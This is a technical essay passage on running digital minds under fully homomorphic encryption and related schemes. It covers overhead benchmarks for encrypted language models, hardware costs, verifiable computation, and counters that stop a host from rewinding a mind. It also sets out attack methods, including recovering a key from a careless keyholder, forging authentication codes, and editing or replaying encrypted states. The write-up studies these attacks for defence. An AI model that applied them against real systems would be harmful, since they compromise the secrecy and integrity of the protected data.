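However, collusion among keyholders does more damage than collusion among MPC hosts. Colluding MPC hosts can read only the shares they have kept, and a complete record of a petabyte-sized mind would be expensive to store. Key shares are tiny, and once enough keyholders pool them, they can read every ciphertext anyone has saved under that key. Refreshing the key shares helps against slow theft, as it does in MPC.

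The keyholders would also have to know what they were decrypting. A host could send them one of the mind's encrypted memories and claim it was a letter from the mind to its sister. They couldn't check by reading the ciphertext, so they would need proof of how the host had produced it.

### Choosing the hosts

A mind would want hosts that lose something if its secrets come out. Rivalry between hosts isn't enough, because two competing drug companies might both want to read the mind of a gifted chemist and could do so by working together. A better partner for one of those companies would be an organisation with no use for the chemist's knowledge and a reputation to lose, such as an insurer that pays out if the mind's secrets leak, or a group that campaigns for digital minds.

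The number of trustworthy hosts the mind must find depends on the protocol. With a three-host system like Dong and colleagues', it needs two that won't collude with anyone. With an SPDZ-style protocol, one trustworthy host is enough to keep its data secret, so the mind could give a share to its most trusted friend and worry less about the other hosts. That friend would need a machine as powerful as the other hosts' machines, and any of those hosts could still stop the mind.

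Protection from governments is harder to combine with speed. Two companies in the same city can be within a millisecond of each other, but they answer to the same courts. Vienna and Bratislava are close enough and in different countries, but both countries are in the European Union and cooperate on police matters. Countries that would reliably refuse to help each other tend to be much farther apart. A mind that feared a state might therefore accept running thousands of times slower than real time, or use threshold FHE and put only the keyholders abroad.

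Deposits could give the hosts a reason to distrust one another. Before the mind starts, whoever prepares it could hide a random number in its state, publish the number's cryptographic hash, and collect a large deposit from each host. Anyone who later revealed the number would prove that somebody had pooled the shares, and would receive the deposits. Each conspirator would then have to worry that another might anonymously reveal the number and collect the money. The scheme fails if the mind's knowledge is worth more than the deposits, or if whoever wants to read the mind is a government that doesn't care about losing them. Conspirators could also combine their shares inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) that gave them the memories they wanted without showing anyone the number.

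## What encrypted computation costs and how fast the cost is falling

Even under threshold FHE, the host has to run the entire mind on ciphertexts. The closest workload anyone has timed is an encrypted language model. Published overhead factors for these models range from 70 to about 10,000, mainly because people measure different things.

### Why 70, 600 and 10,000 can all be right

Al Badawi and colleagues report the highest figure, a gap in running time. Accuracy is a smaller problem, since they found that standard models up to the size of Llama-3-8B remain accurate under careful approximations. Their open-source system, POLARIS, leaves the model unaltered but so far runs only BERT-Tiny and BERT-Mini, language models with at most about 11 million parameters.

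Most of the surveyed systems use shortcuts that might be unacceptable for a mind. A chatbot's designer can replace one function with another that needs fewer encrypted multiplications, retrain the model and check that it still answers well. Doing this to an emulated brain would change how a person thinks.

The lower figures describe Bel-0. Clubic, citing WIRED, reports that it produces about two words per second, compared with 140 for an ordinary model, making it about 70 times slower. It also costs Belfort over 600 times as much to run. Belfort's white paper gives a slightly lower speed of 1.7 tokens per second.

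The factor of 70 measures how much longer a user waits, but not how much more hardware is used. Bel-0 runs on eight of Nvidia's B200 graphics processors (GPUs), while an ordinary model of the same size needs only one to reach 140 words per second. Bel-0 therefore uses eight times the hardware for 70 times as long, or 560 times as much GPU time per word. At 1.7 tokens per second, the ratio is about 660. The reported cost ratio of over 600 fits this calculation, although Belfort's real costs may include other things.

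Running a language model under encryption takes about 10,000 times as long as running it in plaintext on the same hardware. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports passing 128 encrypted tokens through Llama-3-8B in 94.5 seconds on one H100, an older Nvidia GPU. In plaintext, the time for a text this short depends mostly on how fast the GPU can read the model's 16 gigabytes of weights from memory. At the 3.35 terabytes per second that *TurboFHE* lists for the H100, this takes about 5 milliseconds, so the encrypted run took nearly 20,000 times as long as the plaintext minimum. If a real plaintext run takes twice the minimum, the ratio is about 10,000.

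An ordinary server can also read the weights once and use them to produce a token for each of many users. If 15 users shared a GPU and each got 140 tokens per second, the GPU would produce 2,100 tokens per second, about 10,000 times Bel-0's output per GPU. Bel-0 serves one user at a time, but Belfort wants it to serve several at once and estimates that users sharing a B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar. If a B200 rents for $4 an hour, Bel-0 now produces about 190 tokens per dollar, so sharing would make each token about 15 times cheaper.

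Users can share work only if they all use the same weights. A mind's connection strengths are its own, so it could not save money by sharing work with other users, whether it ran encrypted or in plaintext. Its overhead might therefore be closer to the single-user figure of 600 than to the 10,000 of a busy server, if not for the extra work of encrypting the connection strengths, which Bel-0 avoids.

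Evaluation keys would be less of a burden for a mind than for a chatbot company. According to Belfort, the server needs about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys for each secret key, which is another reason for the shared key in the public demonstration. Separate keys for a million customers would take up 45 petabytes. A mind needs only one set at a time, and even if it changed its secret key every day for a century, it would use about 1.6 petabytes of evaluation keys in total.

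### Timings for models of the same size

Comparing encrypted systems is difficult because each team has chosen its own model, hardware and settings. DESILO (2026), which sells encrypted AI, announced in July that a shared FHE benchmark had adopted its system THOR as the reference for language models. THOR runs BERT, which is far smaller than Llama, so anyone comparing systems that run models with 7 or 8 billion parameters still has to use results from separate papers and company pages.

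The table gives the time each system took to process its input before producing any text. The last column is that time multiplied by the number of GPUs and divided by the number of encrypted tokens. Park and colleagues supply the figures for the three oldest systems, NEXUS, MOAI and Cerium.

| Date | System | GPUs | Encrypted input tokens | Time | GPU-seconds per encrypted token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
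| 2025 | NEXUS | 4 A100 | 8 | 415 s | 207 |
| 2025 | MOAI | 1 A100 | 8 | 225 s | 28 |
| Dec 2025 | Cerium | 8 H100 | 128 | 295 s | 18 |
| Dec 2025 | Cerium | 8 B200 | 128 | 134 s | 8.4 |
| Jan 2026 | Park and colleagues | 8 RTX 4090 | 128, after 3,968 in plaintext | 85 s | 5.3 |
| Mar 2026 | Park and colleagues | 8 RTX 5090 | 128 | 15 s | 0.9 |
| Sep 2026 | Fan and colleagues | 1 H100 | 128 | 366 s | 2.9 |
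| Nov 2026 | You and colleagues | 1 H100 | 128 | 94.5 s | 0.7 |
| Nov 2026 | You and colleagues | 8 H100 | 128 | 25.3 s | 1.6 |
| Nov 2026 | Bel-0 | 8 B200 | Up to 128 | Under 5 s | About 0.3 for a full prompt |

The fall from 207 to 0.3 exaggerates the progress. The tests used different GPUs, and a ciphertext can hold thousands of numbers, so a run with only 8 tokens may leave much of it empty. I calculated the NEXUS figure by multiplying its average of 51.84 seconds per token by 8. Park and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, which is slightly smaller than the Llama 3 models in the other rows. Most of that team works for CryptoLab, an encryption company, and Belfort ran the Bel-0 timings itself.

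Comparing Cerium with the later system by You and colleagues is fairer, because both processed 128 tokens on eight H100s. Cerium took 295 seconds, and the system released eleven months later took 25.3, making it nearly 12 times as fast. Most of this speedup probably came from a better encrypted algorithm. When You and colleagues ran Cerium's program on eight GPUs of another type, their system was only 1.24 times as fast as Cerium. For the 25.3-second result, they used a different design, Sylph, which they rebuilt from its published description.

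The speedup for encrypted BERT-base came from better software. THOR originally took 602 seconds on one A100, and DESILO says it has since cut that to about 2 minutes. You et al. ran THOR's method in 24.6 seconds on the same type of GPU.

Reported progress in generating text has been even faster. Park and colleagues needed 33 seconds for each output token in January 2026 and only one second in March. Newer GPUs explain a little of that gain. Park and colleagues used eight RTX 4090s in January and eight RTX 5090s in March, and the BERT program by You and colleagues ran 1.6 times as fast on the newer set. The January system also had to handle thousands of plaintext tokens, while the March figures may come from a much shorter text.

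The March result also weakens De Poorter's claim that Belfort's Bel-0 is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. Bel-0 is that much faster than Park and colleagues' January system, but only about twice as fast as their March system, which ran on consumer graphics cards.

### Speed for one mind or for many

Timings averaged over a large batch would be of little use to a single mind, which needs the result of one step before it can begin the next. *Terrazzo* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026) reports 7.04 seconds per input for BERT-base on one RTX 5090. This is an average over 256 inputs processed together, and the whole batch takes about half an hour, which would suit a company with 256 documents to classify. You et al. took 17.8 seconds for a single input on the same card, a worse average but a far shorter wait.

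Extra GPUs shorten the wait only up to a point, because they have to exchange encrypted data. The Llama program from You et al. ran 3.7 times as fast on eight H100s as on one, so it used more than twice as much GPU time in total. Bootstrapping ran only 1.6 times as fast on eight H100s, and on RTX 4090s, which have slow connections between them, extra cards did not help at all.

A mind with plenty of money could therefore pay to run faster, but each further increase in speed would cost more than the last. If money were short, it would do better to run slowly on the fewest GPUs that could hold it.

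### Fifteen years of faster bootstrapping

Bootstrapping has the longest record of measurements. Gentry and Halevi built the first complete version of Gentry's scheme in 2011, and bootstrapping a single encrypted bit took from 30 seconds at their smallest setting to 30 minutes at their largest.

Ducas and Micciancio's FHEW refreshed a single encrypted bit in under a second in 2015, and TFHE cut this to under a tenth of a second in 2016. CKKS took longer per refresh but handled many numbers at once. Its first refresh method, published in 2018, took about 140 seconds for 128 numbers, or 1.1 seconds per number.

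Cerium now has a reported CKKS bootstrap time of 7.5 milliseconds on several GPUs. You et al. reported 18.8 milliseconds on a single H100, for a ciphertext that can hold 32,768 numbers. If the ciphertext is full, that is about 0.6 microseconds per number, nearly 2 million times faster than in 2018.

The time for one refresh has fallen by a factor of 240,000 since Gentry and Halevi's 2011 program at its largest setting, equivalent to halving about every ten months for almost fifteen years. But that program ran on an ordinary workstation and refreshed an exact bit, whereas Cerium uses modern GPUs and refreshes approximate numbers. Much of the early improvement also came from replacing Gentry's first scheme with very different ones, and nobody can count on that happening every few years.

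### Which gains can happen again

If general computing speed doubles, encrypted and plaintext programs both run twice as fast, so the relative overhead of encryption stays the same. Every mind would cost less to run, but an encrypted mind competing for work would still be at the same relative disadvantage to unencrypted rivals.

AI hardware has been improving in a way that increases the overhead. FHE needs exact integer arithmetic, while GPU makers have focused mostly on low-precision arithmetic, which is enough for ordinary neural networks. Nvidia's stated peak for 16-bit arithmetic rose from 312 trillion operations per second on the A100 to 989 trillion on the H100, a factor of 3.2. For 32-bit integer arithmetic, You et al. list an increase by a factor of only 1.7, and their encrypted Llama ran 1.7 times as fast on the newer GPU. If a plaintext program made full use of the new circuits,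 its speed advantage over the encrypted version would almost double.

Reducing the overhead itself requires ideas that speed up only encrypted programs. Fan and colleagues rearranged how their system packs numbers into ciphertexts and cut the time for Llama-3-8B from 1,651.9 seconds to 366.4, with the same GPU and security settings. Once a team has found a good arrangement, it can't get the same speedup again, so the next improvement has to come from elsewhere, such as fewer bootstraps or a new scheme.

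In 2025, Craig Gentry and Yongwoo Lee introduced a scheme that multiplies encrypted matrices directly, which CKKS can't do. DESILO (2026), where Lee is chief scientist, calls it a fifth generation of FHE. A straightforward GPU version would need terabytes of memory even for small language models, so Shokri and Tsoutsos reorganised the calculation to fit on one card. On an A100, their system averaged 29.98 seconds per BERT input, slower than the 24.6 seconds that You and colleagues later achieved with CKKS. The new scheme may improve with more work, but so far the gains from this fundamental change in the mathematics have been about the same size as those from careful programming.

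These one-off gains have come quickly because the field is young and few people had tried to run large models under FHE. If the past year's twelvefold gain were repeated every year, encrypted Llama would run faster than plaintext Llama in about four years, which is impossible on equally good hardware and software. The improvement must slow down, but we can't tell from the timings whether it will slow at an overhead of 1,000 times or 10 times.

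### Chips built for encrypted computing

A chip designed for FHE could remove the slowdown caused by using hardware built for other purposes. Intel has made one, called Heracles, and reports that the chip ran selected FHE operations between 1,074 and 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Xeon, an ordinary server processor.

The overhead of 10,000 can't simply be divided by Heracles's speedup of up to 5,547, because the overhead assumes a GPU and the speedup is relative to a Xeon, which is much slower at this kind of work. If a GPU is 100 times as fast as the Xeon, Heracles would be 11 to 55 times as fast as the GPU, and the overhead would fall to between 180 and 930. Intel's comparison also leaves out a complete language model, which would test how quickly the chip can move enormous ciphertexts and keys as well as multiply them.

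Among smaller companies, the start-up Niobium is developing an FHE chip, and Belfort raised $6 million in 2025 partly to develop another, according to Tech.eu's *KU Leuven spinoff Belfort unveils encrypted-compute accelerator and raises $6M* (2025). Belfort was already selling access to a hardware accelerator through Amazon's cloud. De Poorter expects that by 2029 Belfort's future hardware will make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house.

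Belfort could meet this target without making encryption affordable for a mind. A company that buys its own GPU and uses it for 15 minutes a day pays for nearly 24 hours of idle time, so a cloud service that kept its chips busy could charge less even with an overhead of around 50-fold. A mind that thinks all day would never leave its GPU idle, so it could not save money this way.

Belfort also plans to design a model, Bel-1, for encrypted computing from the start. Bel-1 is due in 2027, and Belfort is aiming for 27 and 70 billion parameters in its next two generations. Someone creating an artificial mind could likewise choose a structure with few thresholds and few long chains of multiplications, but an emulated brain has to keep the structure of the brain it copies.

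### How low the overhead could go

There is no known proof that FHE must take much more computation than working on plaintext. In 2012, Gentry, Halevi and Smart showed how to run a sufficiently wide computation with polylog overhead, which grows only as a fixed power of the logarithm of the security level. A security level of 128 means that an attacker needs about 2^128 operations, and the base-2 logarithm of 128 is 7. Doubling the level to 256 squares the number of operations an attacker needs but raises the logarithm only to 8. Even if the overhead grew as the cube of the logarithm, the overhead of running a mind at the higher level would be only about half again as large.

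The theorem doesn't give the overhead at level 128, because it leaves out constant factors. It would hold whether the constant was 3 or 3 million.

The small cipher from the section on FHE gives a rough idea of how far existing methods might reduce the overhead. To multiply an encrypted number by a public one, the host multiplies both halves of the ciphertext, which takes two multiplications instead of one. The encrypted numbers are also longer. If they have 48 bits and the plaintext program uses 16, each multiplication takes roughly nine times as much work, because the work grows with the square of the length. This part of the calculation would therefore take about 18 times as much work as it does in plaintext. Bootstrapping, rearranging numbers inside ciphertexts and approximating functions would add more work, and encrypting the connection strengths would at least double the number of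 multiplications.

By this rough estimate, Christiano's guess that mature FHE will have an overhead of 100 to 1,000 times looks reasonable. The overhead of 2 times that he hopes for in a whole system would need a different kind of encryption.

In theory, looking up encrypted memories could also be more efficient than it is in today's systems. Lin, Mook and Wichs showed in 2023 that a host can prepare the data in advance so that it can look up an encrypted address without processing every stored memory. The prepared data take up far more space than the original, and the method is still a long way from practical use. But it could eventually help a mind with a lifetime of rarely used memories more than a faster chip would.

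### The bill for a brain

Estimates of the computing power needed for a human brain vary even more than estimates of FHE's overhead. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith thought that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. That software might work quite differently from a brain, and reproducing a particular person would probably take more computing power. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation gives 10^18 operations per second for a network of spiking neurons and 10^22 for a model that follows the electrical activity within each neuron.

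An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second at its peak. The table shows how many H100s, all running at that rate, it would take to run one brain at normal speed. A B200 is roughly twice as fast, so it would take about half as many.

| Estimate | Plaintext | 100 times overhead | 1,000 times overhead | 10,000 times overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a brain's abilities, 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
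| Spiking neurons, 10^18 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Detailed electrical activity, 10^22 | 10 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |

If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, Carlsmith's estimate implies that running a mind would cost about $17,500 a year in plaintext and $175 million a year at a 10,000-fold overhead, which a billionaire could pay for a while. At the same overhead, the spiking network would cost $175 billion a year, and its GPUs alone would draw about 7 gigawatts, the output of seven large nuclear reactors. The most detailed model is infeasible at any overhead in the table.

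If the price of computing halved every two and a half years and the encryption overhead never improved, running an encrypted mind in about 33 years would cost what running the same mind in plaintext costs today. By then, running it in plaintext would cost $1.75 a year.

These calculations assume that a brain simulation would have about the same overhead as a language model and that thousands of GPUs could share the work perfectly. The second assumption is weaker. Suppose each step simulates a millisecond of brain activity and needs one bootstrap. At 7.5 milliseconds per bootstrap, the mind would run 7.5 times slower than real time however many GPUs it had. If each step needed four bootstraps in a row, it would run 30 times slower. An emulation could reduce the slowdown by running several steps between bootstraps, but only if each step used very few multiplications in a row.

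### Room for an encrypted mind

Memory may limit an encrypted mind before computing power does. Zanichelli and colleagues' lower estimate of the memory needed for a human-scale simulation is 1 petabyte, which would fit on 12,500 H100s. If the simulation stores each number in 2 bytes and encryption expands that to 650 bytes, as with AR-HE's settings, the state would grow to 325 petabytes and fill about 4 million H100s. That is 400 times as many as the computation would need under Carlsmith's estimate and the highest overhead in the table.

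Disks would be much cheaper, but the host would have to read the state from them at every step. Even GPU memory is slow compared with a neuron. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes of memory, so a step that used every encrypted connection would take at least that long. Storing the connection strengths at a lower level would reduce the space and the reading time.

How much encryption enlarges data depends greatly on how the programmer packs the data. Bel-0 adds only about half a megabyte of network traffic for an encrypted prompt of up to 128 tokens. At the other extreme, IETF's *Hackathon*, slides from an internet standards meeting, describes a program that decides whether an encrypted picture shows a cat. Encryption expands the 32-by-32-pixel picture from about 3 kilobytes to 192 megabytes. An encrypted mind that saw 24 of these low-resolution pictures per second would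 receive 4.6 gigabytes of data per second.

Fan and colleagues left the weights in plaintext and fitted their whole Llama calculation into 58.9 gibibytes on a single H100. Shokri and Tsoutsos also keep every weight at its original size. If encrypted at 650 bytes each, the 8 billion weights of a Llama-sized artificial mind would fill 5.2 terabytes, or the memory of 65 H100s. Renting that many at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.1 million a year, before allowing for the extra multiplications.

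## Whether a host can edit, copy or rewind a mind it cannot read

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) gives a mind only secrecy. A host can run an encrypted mind because FHE ciphertexts are malleable, meaning that the host can change a ciphertext so that the hidden message changes in a known way. The host can use this property to run the mind's own program or any other program.

### Changing a message without reading it

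In the small cipher from the section on FHE, the ciphertext (123, 62) hides a 2. If the host adds 100 to the second number, the ciphertext becomes (123, 162). To decrypt it, the user subtracts 7 × 123 = 861 from 162 and gets −699, which is 301 modulo 1000. The user reads this as a 3. The host has raised the message by one without learning what it was before or after.

The host can also write a message of its own. The pair (0, 500) decrypts to 5 under every key, because the key multiplies the first number, which is zero. In general, (0, 100m) is a valid ciphertext of any m the host chooses.

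The same tricks work in CKKS. The host can multiply the numbers in a ciphertext by an unencrypted list that has a 0 wherever it wants to silence a signal, a 2 wherever it wants to double one and a 1 everywhere else.

The harm a host can do by editing ciphertexts depends on what it knows about the mind's layout. To run a brain emulation, the host needs the general rules of the program C, which might show which ciphertexts hold which brain regions. With that map, it could double every signal leaving the amygdala, which is involved in fear, or silence the hippocampus so that the mind formed no new memories. It could also replace one region's current ciphertexts with last year's. If the designer hid the wiring behind encrypted switches, most edits would do random damage, but the host would still know where sensory signals enter.

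The host can't see what its edits do. After doubling the signals, it has only new random-looking numbers, and it can't tell whether the mind is terrified, having a seizure or unaffected. It could practise on an unencrypted mind of similar design, or look for clues in whatever the encrypted mind sends out. If the host can read the mind's letters, or can at least tell when they stop, it can try one edit after another and compare the results.

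A careless keyholder could reveal the key by decrypting whatever the host submits, if the host can tell from the keyholder's behaviour whether each answer was 0 or 1. The host submits (1, x) for increasing values of x. Decryption subtracts the key, 7, from x, and the result rounds to 0 until x reaches 57, when the difference is 50 and rounds up to 1. The host then subtracts 50 from 57 to get the key.

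Cascudo, Costache and colleagues note in *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (2026) that attackers can exploit malleability to recover keys in some real deployments. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) applies an attack of this kind to CKKS. Keyholders therefore need to reject altered ciphertexts before decrypting them.

### An examiner inside the encryption

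In an online discussion of encrypted minds, one commenter suggested that an observer could encrypt a copy of themselves under the mind's key. The host would run the copy alongside the mind, and the copy could inspect every thought. A simpler program written to examine the mind would work the same way.

The examiner's findings would be ciphertexts, so only someone with the secret key could read them. If the keyholders refused to decrypt them, nobody outside the encryption, including the person who made the copy, would learn anything.

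But the findings could still affect the mind, because an encrypted program can act on a decision that nobody outside can read. The examiner could replace the mind's state with a more obedient version whenever the mind was about to refuse an order. The host could automate trial and error in the same way. Its program would try many edits, run the mind forward under each, score the reactions and keep the edit that scored best, though the host would not know which one that was.

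Being unreadable to the host therefore protects a mind less than it first appears to. The main obstacles are practical, since the host would have to write an examiner that worked on a mind it had never seen, without being able to check for mistakes, and every trial would need another encrypted run. The extra runs become less of an obstacle as FHE gets more efficient.

### Codes that travel with the data

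A signature can protect a stored state, but under FHE the host produces a new state at every step and has no key to sign it with. Christiano's original controller avoids this problem by computing and signing each new state itself. When the host does the computing, the mind needs a check that remains valid as the data change.

One idea is to borrow the authentication codes of SPDZ-style protocols and encrypt every value v together with its code, k × v, where k is a secret number. When the host adds two values, it also adds their codes, which gives a valid code for the sum. In MPC, a host can't forge a code because it doesn't know k.

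Under FHE, a host can forge an authentication code without knowing k. To raise a value by 1, it divides the encrypted code by the encrypted value, which gives an encrypted k, and adds that to the code. The forged pair then passes the check. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) studies schemes that try to verify FHE with little computation, against an attacker who has only the evaluation keys, which a host always has.

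### Proving a computation

Succinct proofs take more computation but are much harder to forge. They rely on the fact that two different polynomials can agree at only a limited number of points, which is at most 1,000 if neither has a degree above 1,000. A checker who compares two such polynomials at a point chosen at random from a trillion will miss the difference with a probability of at most one in a billion.

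To prove that it ran a mind's program correctly, the host does roughly the following:

1. It records every intermediate value and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so that it can't change the record later.
2. It turns the claim that every operation was correct into a claim that certain polynomials are equal.
3. It receives a random point, or derives one from the fingerprint in a way it can't control.
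4. It gives the polynomials' values at that point, with evidence that they match the fingerprint.

The checker tests only a few equations. When the intermediate values are ciphertexts, cryptographers call the result verifiable FHE.

Alternatively, the host can compute the proof under encryption, so that it covers the hidden messages instead of the ciphertexts. This can be faster, but Cascudo and colleagues point out that only someone who can decrypt the proof can check it, and that the method doesn't support CKKS. It can also leak information, because a host could use an encrypted examiner to spoil the proof only when a particular hidden bit is 1, then watch whether the checker accepts it. Yeoh, Eloul and colleagues (2026) warn in *Northstar* that this approach leaks at least one bit.

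### What the proofs cost

Proofs about ciphertexts take a lot of computation because FHE and ordinary proof systems use different kinds of arithmetic. Ciphertexts are also large, and the rounding that controls their noise is awkward to express with polynomials.

Yeoh and colleagues compare systems that prove that one TFHE bootstrap, the operation that would decide whether a neuron fires, was computed correctly. Without a proof, the operation takes 71 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The table shows the resources needed to prove it. The figures for Zama and for the smaller HasteBoots proof come from earlier publications, so they may have been measured on different machines.

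| System | Time to prove | Compared with 71 ms | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zama | 25 minutes | 21,000 times | 4 ms | 0.2 MB |
| HasteBoots, fast version | 3.25 s | 46 times | 227 ms | 162.5 MB |
| HasteBoots, small proof | 106 s | 1,500 times | 5 ms | 4.9 MB |
| Yeoh and colleagues | 7.31 s | 103 times | 32 ms | 0.84 MB |

Suppose an emulation of 86 billion neurons needed one bootstrap per neuron every millisecond. If each bootstrap took 7.31 seconds to prove, proving one second of the emulation's life would take a single machine 20 million years. Proving many operations together should reduce this time, but it would need to fall enormously to be practical.

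Cascudo and colleagues estimated in 2025 that proving one encrypted CKKS multiplication would take 25 seconds on up to 48 processor threads. Their 2026 system handles three small neural networks, each with 30 inputs, two hidden layers and between 48 and 192 encrypted multiplications. Checking that the values stay within the ranges required for rounding took between 84 seconds and just under six minutes on one thread. They estimated the remaining parts, one of which adds about 160 megabytes to the proof. The networks are too shallow to need bootstrapping, whereas Kanpak and Unat's encrypted GPT-2 needed 1,072 bootstraps per token.

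Proofs about plaintext give an idea of how long proving alone might take once the methods mature. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter language model. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Producing the proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Christiano hoped for a figure closer to 2 than to 100, and even without encryption this result is still well above 2.

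Solberg had to rewrite the model in whole-number arithmetic to get this result, because floating-point arithmetic on GPUs can give slightly different answers each run. The rewritten model's top token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time, which would be a serious change to a person. FHE avoids this problem because it already works with exact whole numbers. A proof about ciphertexts also reveals nothing the host doesn't already have, whereas Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of his proofs would leak a private model's weights.

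The two overheads multiply. If FHE makes a mind 10,000 times as expensive to run and proving multiplies that cost by 100, the mind becomes a million times as expensive to run, so one day with both protections would cost as much as about 2,700 years without them.

A second host could check the first with much less work. Both would run the same encrypted mind, and because the arithmetic is exact, their ciphertexts should match. If they differ at the end of a day, a judge can check whether they matched halfway through the day, then halfway through the disputed part, and so on. With millisecond steps, a day has 86.4 million steps, so about 27 checks would find the first one where the hosts disagree. The judge then computes that step to see which host is wrong.

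This is a version of refereed delegation, an established method. Solberg describes it as needing an honest party with the model's weights, but with FHE that party could hold them in encrypted form. Checking would roughly double the computation, as long as one of the two hosts was honest. But if encrypted minds have experiences, the second run might make the mind live through the same day again.

### Who checks, and what a failed check can stop

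The mind can't reliably check its own proofs, because a host that can replace the program C can substitute one that makes the mind believe every check has passed. The checker has to be something the host can't alter, such as Christiano's obfuscated controller, the keyholders in threshold FHE, or an outside agency. Proofs about ciphertexts suit an agency because it can check them without holding a key or reading the mind.

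If a proof fails, the controller or keyholders can refuse to decrypt the mind's output or accept its new state. The failure may come from a faulty memory chip rather than cheating. The host could return to the last proven state and run the same inputs again, and an honest rerun would give the mind the life it should have had. After repeated failures, someone with a recent copy could move the mind to another host.

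However, a proof covers only the run that the host submits. A host could copy the encrypted state, double the fear signals in the copy, run it for a year and delete it. Meanwhile, the host could run the original correctly and produce a valid proof for every step, and those proofs would not reveal the altered copy to anyone checking them.

This is a weakness of the less compute-intensive version of Christiano's design, in which the host runs the brain under FHE. In the original version, only the controller can run the mind, so the host can't run an altered one. Using a new encryption key for each period of the mind's life, and releasing the next evaluation key only after a valid proof, wouldn't solve the problem, because the host could get each key with an honest run and then use it on the altered copy.

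### Runs that pass every proof

A host can rewind a mind and still pass every proof, because it has run the correct program on a state with a valid signature. *Secure homes for digital people* states that nothing on classical computers can prevent an attacker from running many valid histories.

An attacker could save a snapshot of someone and try a billion different approaches on it. If a cautious person would give in to one approach in a million, the attacker should expect about a thousand successes. The attacker could then repeat the process from the most useful of these. A person whom the host has reset might also have told the outside world something they no longer remember.

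FHE makes it harder to rewind a mind and try different approaches on it if the mind's replies are encrypted too, since the attacker can't tell which approach worked. Keyholders could also keep a record of every step and refuse to decrypt two different replies from the same step. Neither measure stops extra copies from running or helps if the mind needs to send readable messages.

Christiano proposes three ways to enforce a single timeline. In each, the controller requires evidence, before accepting a new input, that nobody has already run the mind from its current state.

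### A counter the host cannot reset

The simplest method uses a small tamper-resistant chip with a secret signing key and a counter. The chip signs each input together with the current count, then raises the count by one. The controller accepts an input only if the chip signed it with a count that matches the mind's current step.

Suppose the mind is at step 500 and a letter arrives. The chip signs the letter together with the number 500, then advances to 501. The controller accepts the letter and the mind reads it. The host then restores the state from step 500 and tries a different letter. The chip can sign that letter only with 501 or a later number, but the restored mind will accept only 500.

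To make an authorised copy, the mind needs the public key of a second chip, preferably a key signed by the manufacturer. Both copies can then continue, each with its own counter. The chip could be very simple, because it can sign a short hash of each input instead of the whole input. A trusted outsider could replace the chip, but every new input would then require a round trip over the network.

The chip is in the host's building, so an attack like TEE.fail is a concern. A host that extracted the chip's signing key could rewind the mind but still couldn't read it, because the chip never has access to the mind's thoughts.

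The counter also doesn't prevent exact replays. The host keeps the old signatures, so it can restore step 500 and supply the same letter again, making the mind relive the same day as many times as the host likes. The host learns nothing new from this, but it could use replays to make someone repeat their worst day.

### Devices that reveal one of two secrets

Christiano's second method needs simpler hardware. Each device holds two secrets and will reveal either one, but never both. A trusted manufacturer gives device number n two signatures, one on (n, 0) and one on (n, 1). The mind's state includes a list of 100 unused devices, and each new input works as follows:

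1. The host gives the controller the input and the serial numbers of 100 new devices for the step after this one.
2. The controller computes a hash of all this, which is a string of 100 bits, and sends it to the host.
3. For each bit, the host asks the matching device on the current list for one of its secrets, the first if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1.
4. The controller checks all 100 signatures and, if they are correct, runs the mind.

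If the host rewinds the mind and tries another input, about half the bits of the hash will change. The host will then need about 50 secrets that the devices will no longer reveal.

A 100-bit hash is too short for real use. An attacker could prepare two letters with the same hash by trying about 2^50 variations in wording and spacing, which a few graphics processors could probably do within days. A 256-bit hash would prevent this but would need 256 devices for each input.

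The devices would also run out quickly. If each input used 100 devices, a mind that received one input a second would use 8.64 million a day. A mind that accepted one batch of messages a day would use 36,500 a year, which is more realistic, but its conversations would be slow.

Cryptographers call such a device a one-time memory. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) describes how an earlier group used it to build one-time programs, which anyone can run only once, on an input of their choice. A mind that nobody can rewind is in effect a chain of one-time programs, one for each step.

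### A secret that nobody can copy

The third method replaces the manufacturer with quantum physics. A quantum computer can hold a superposition of two values, which is a state that combines both, but measuring it leaves only one of them. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Christiano's sketch works like this:

1. The host has 100 functions that are hard to invert, and for each one its quantum computer holds a superposition of two inputs that give the same output.
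2. The host can measure the state to get one input, but it can't feasibly find both.
3. Without measuring which input it has, the host can pass a quantum test to show that it holds the superposition.
4. Before each new step, the controller sends encrypted instructions for turning the old secrets into new ones, and asks for measurements that prove the change and make it irreversible.

To make an authorised copy, the controller has the quantum computer expand the 100 secrets to 400, then uses 200 to check the work and gives 100 to each copy. Christiano gives the idea "at least 85% odds" of working, but says the fourth step needs new ideas from an expert. The protection also starts only after the mind has set up its first secret, so an attacker with an older snapshot could make many copies and set up a separate secret for each.

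Later work may have supplied much of what Christiano was missing. A one-shot signature scheme has a quantum signing key that can sign any message, but only one, because signing destroys the key. *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (Huang and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) credits Shmueli and Zhandry (2025) with the first construction. Without idealised assumptions, that construction relies on LWE and on a form of iO that resists quantum computers, and Christiano's controller already needs iO.

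A mind could use these signatures as a counter that needs no trusted chip. Its state would contain the public key for the current step. To deliver a letter, the host would create a new quantum key, then use the old key to sign the letter and the new public key together. The controller would check the signature and store the new public key for the next step. If the host rewound the mind, the restored mind would accept only a signature from a key the host had already used up.

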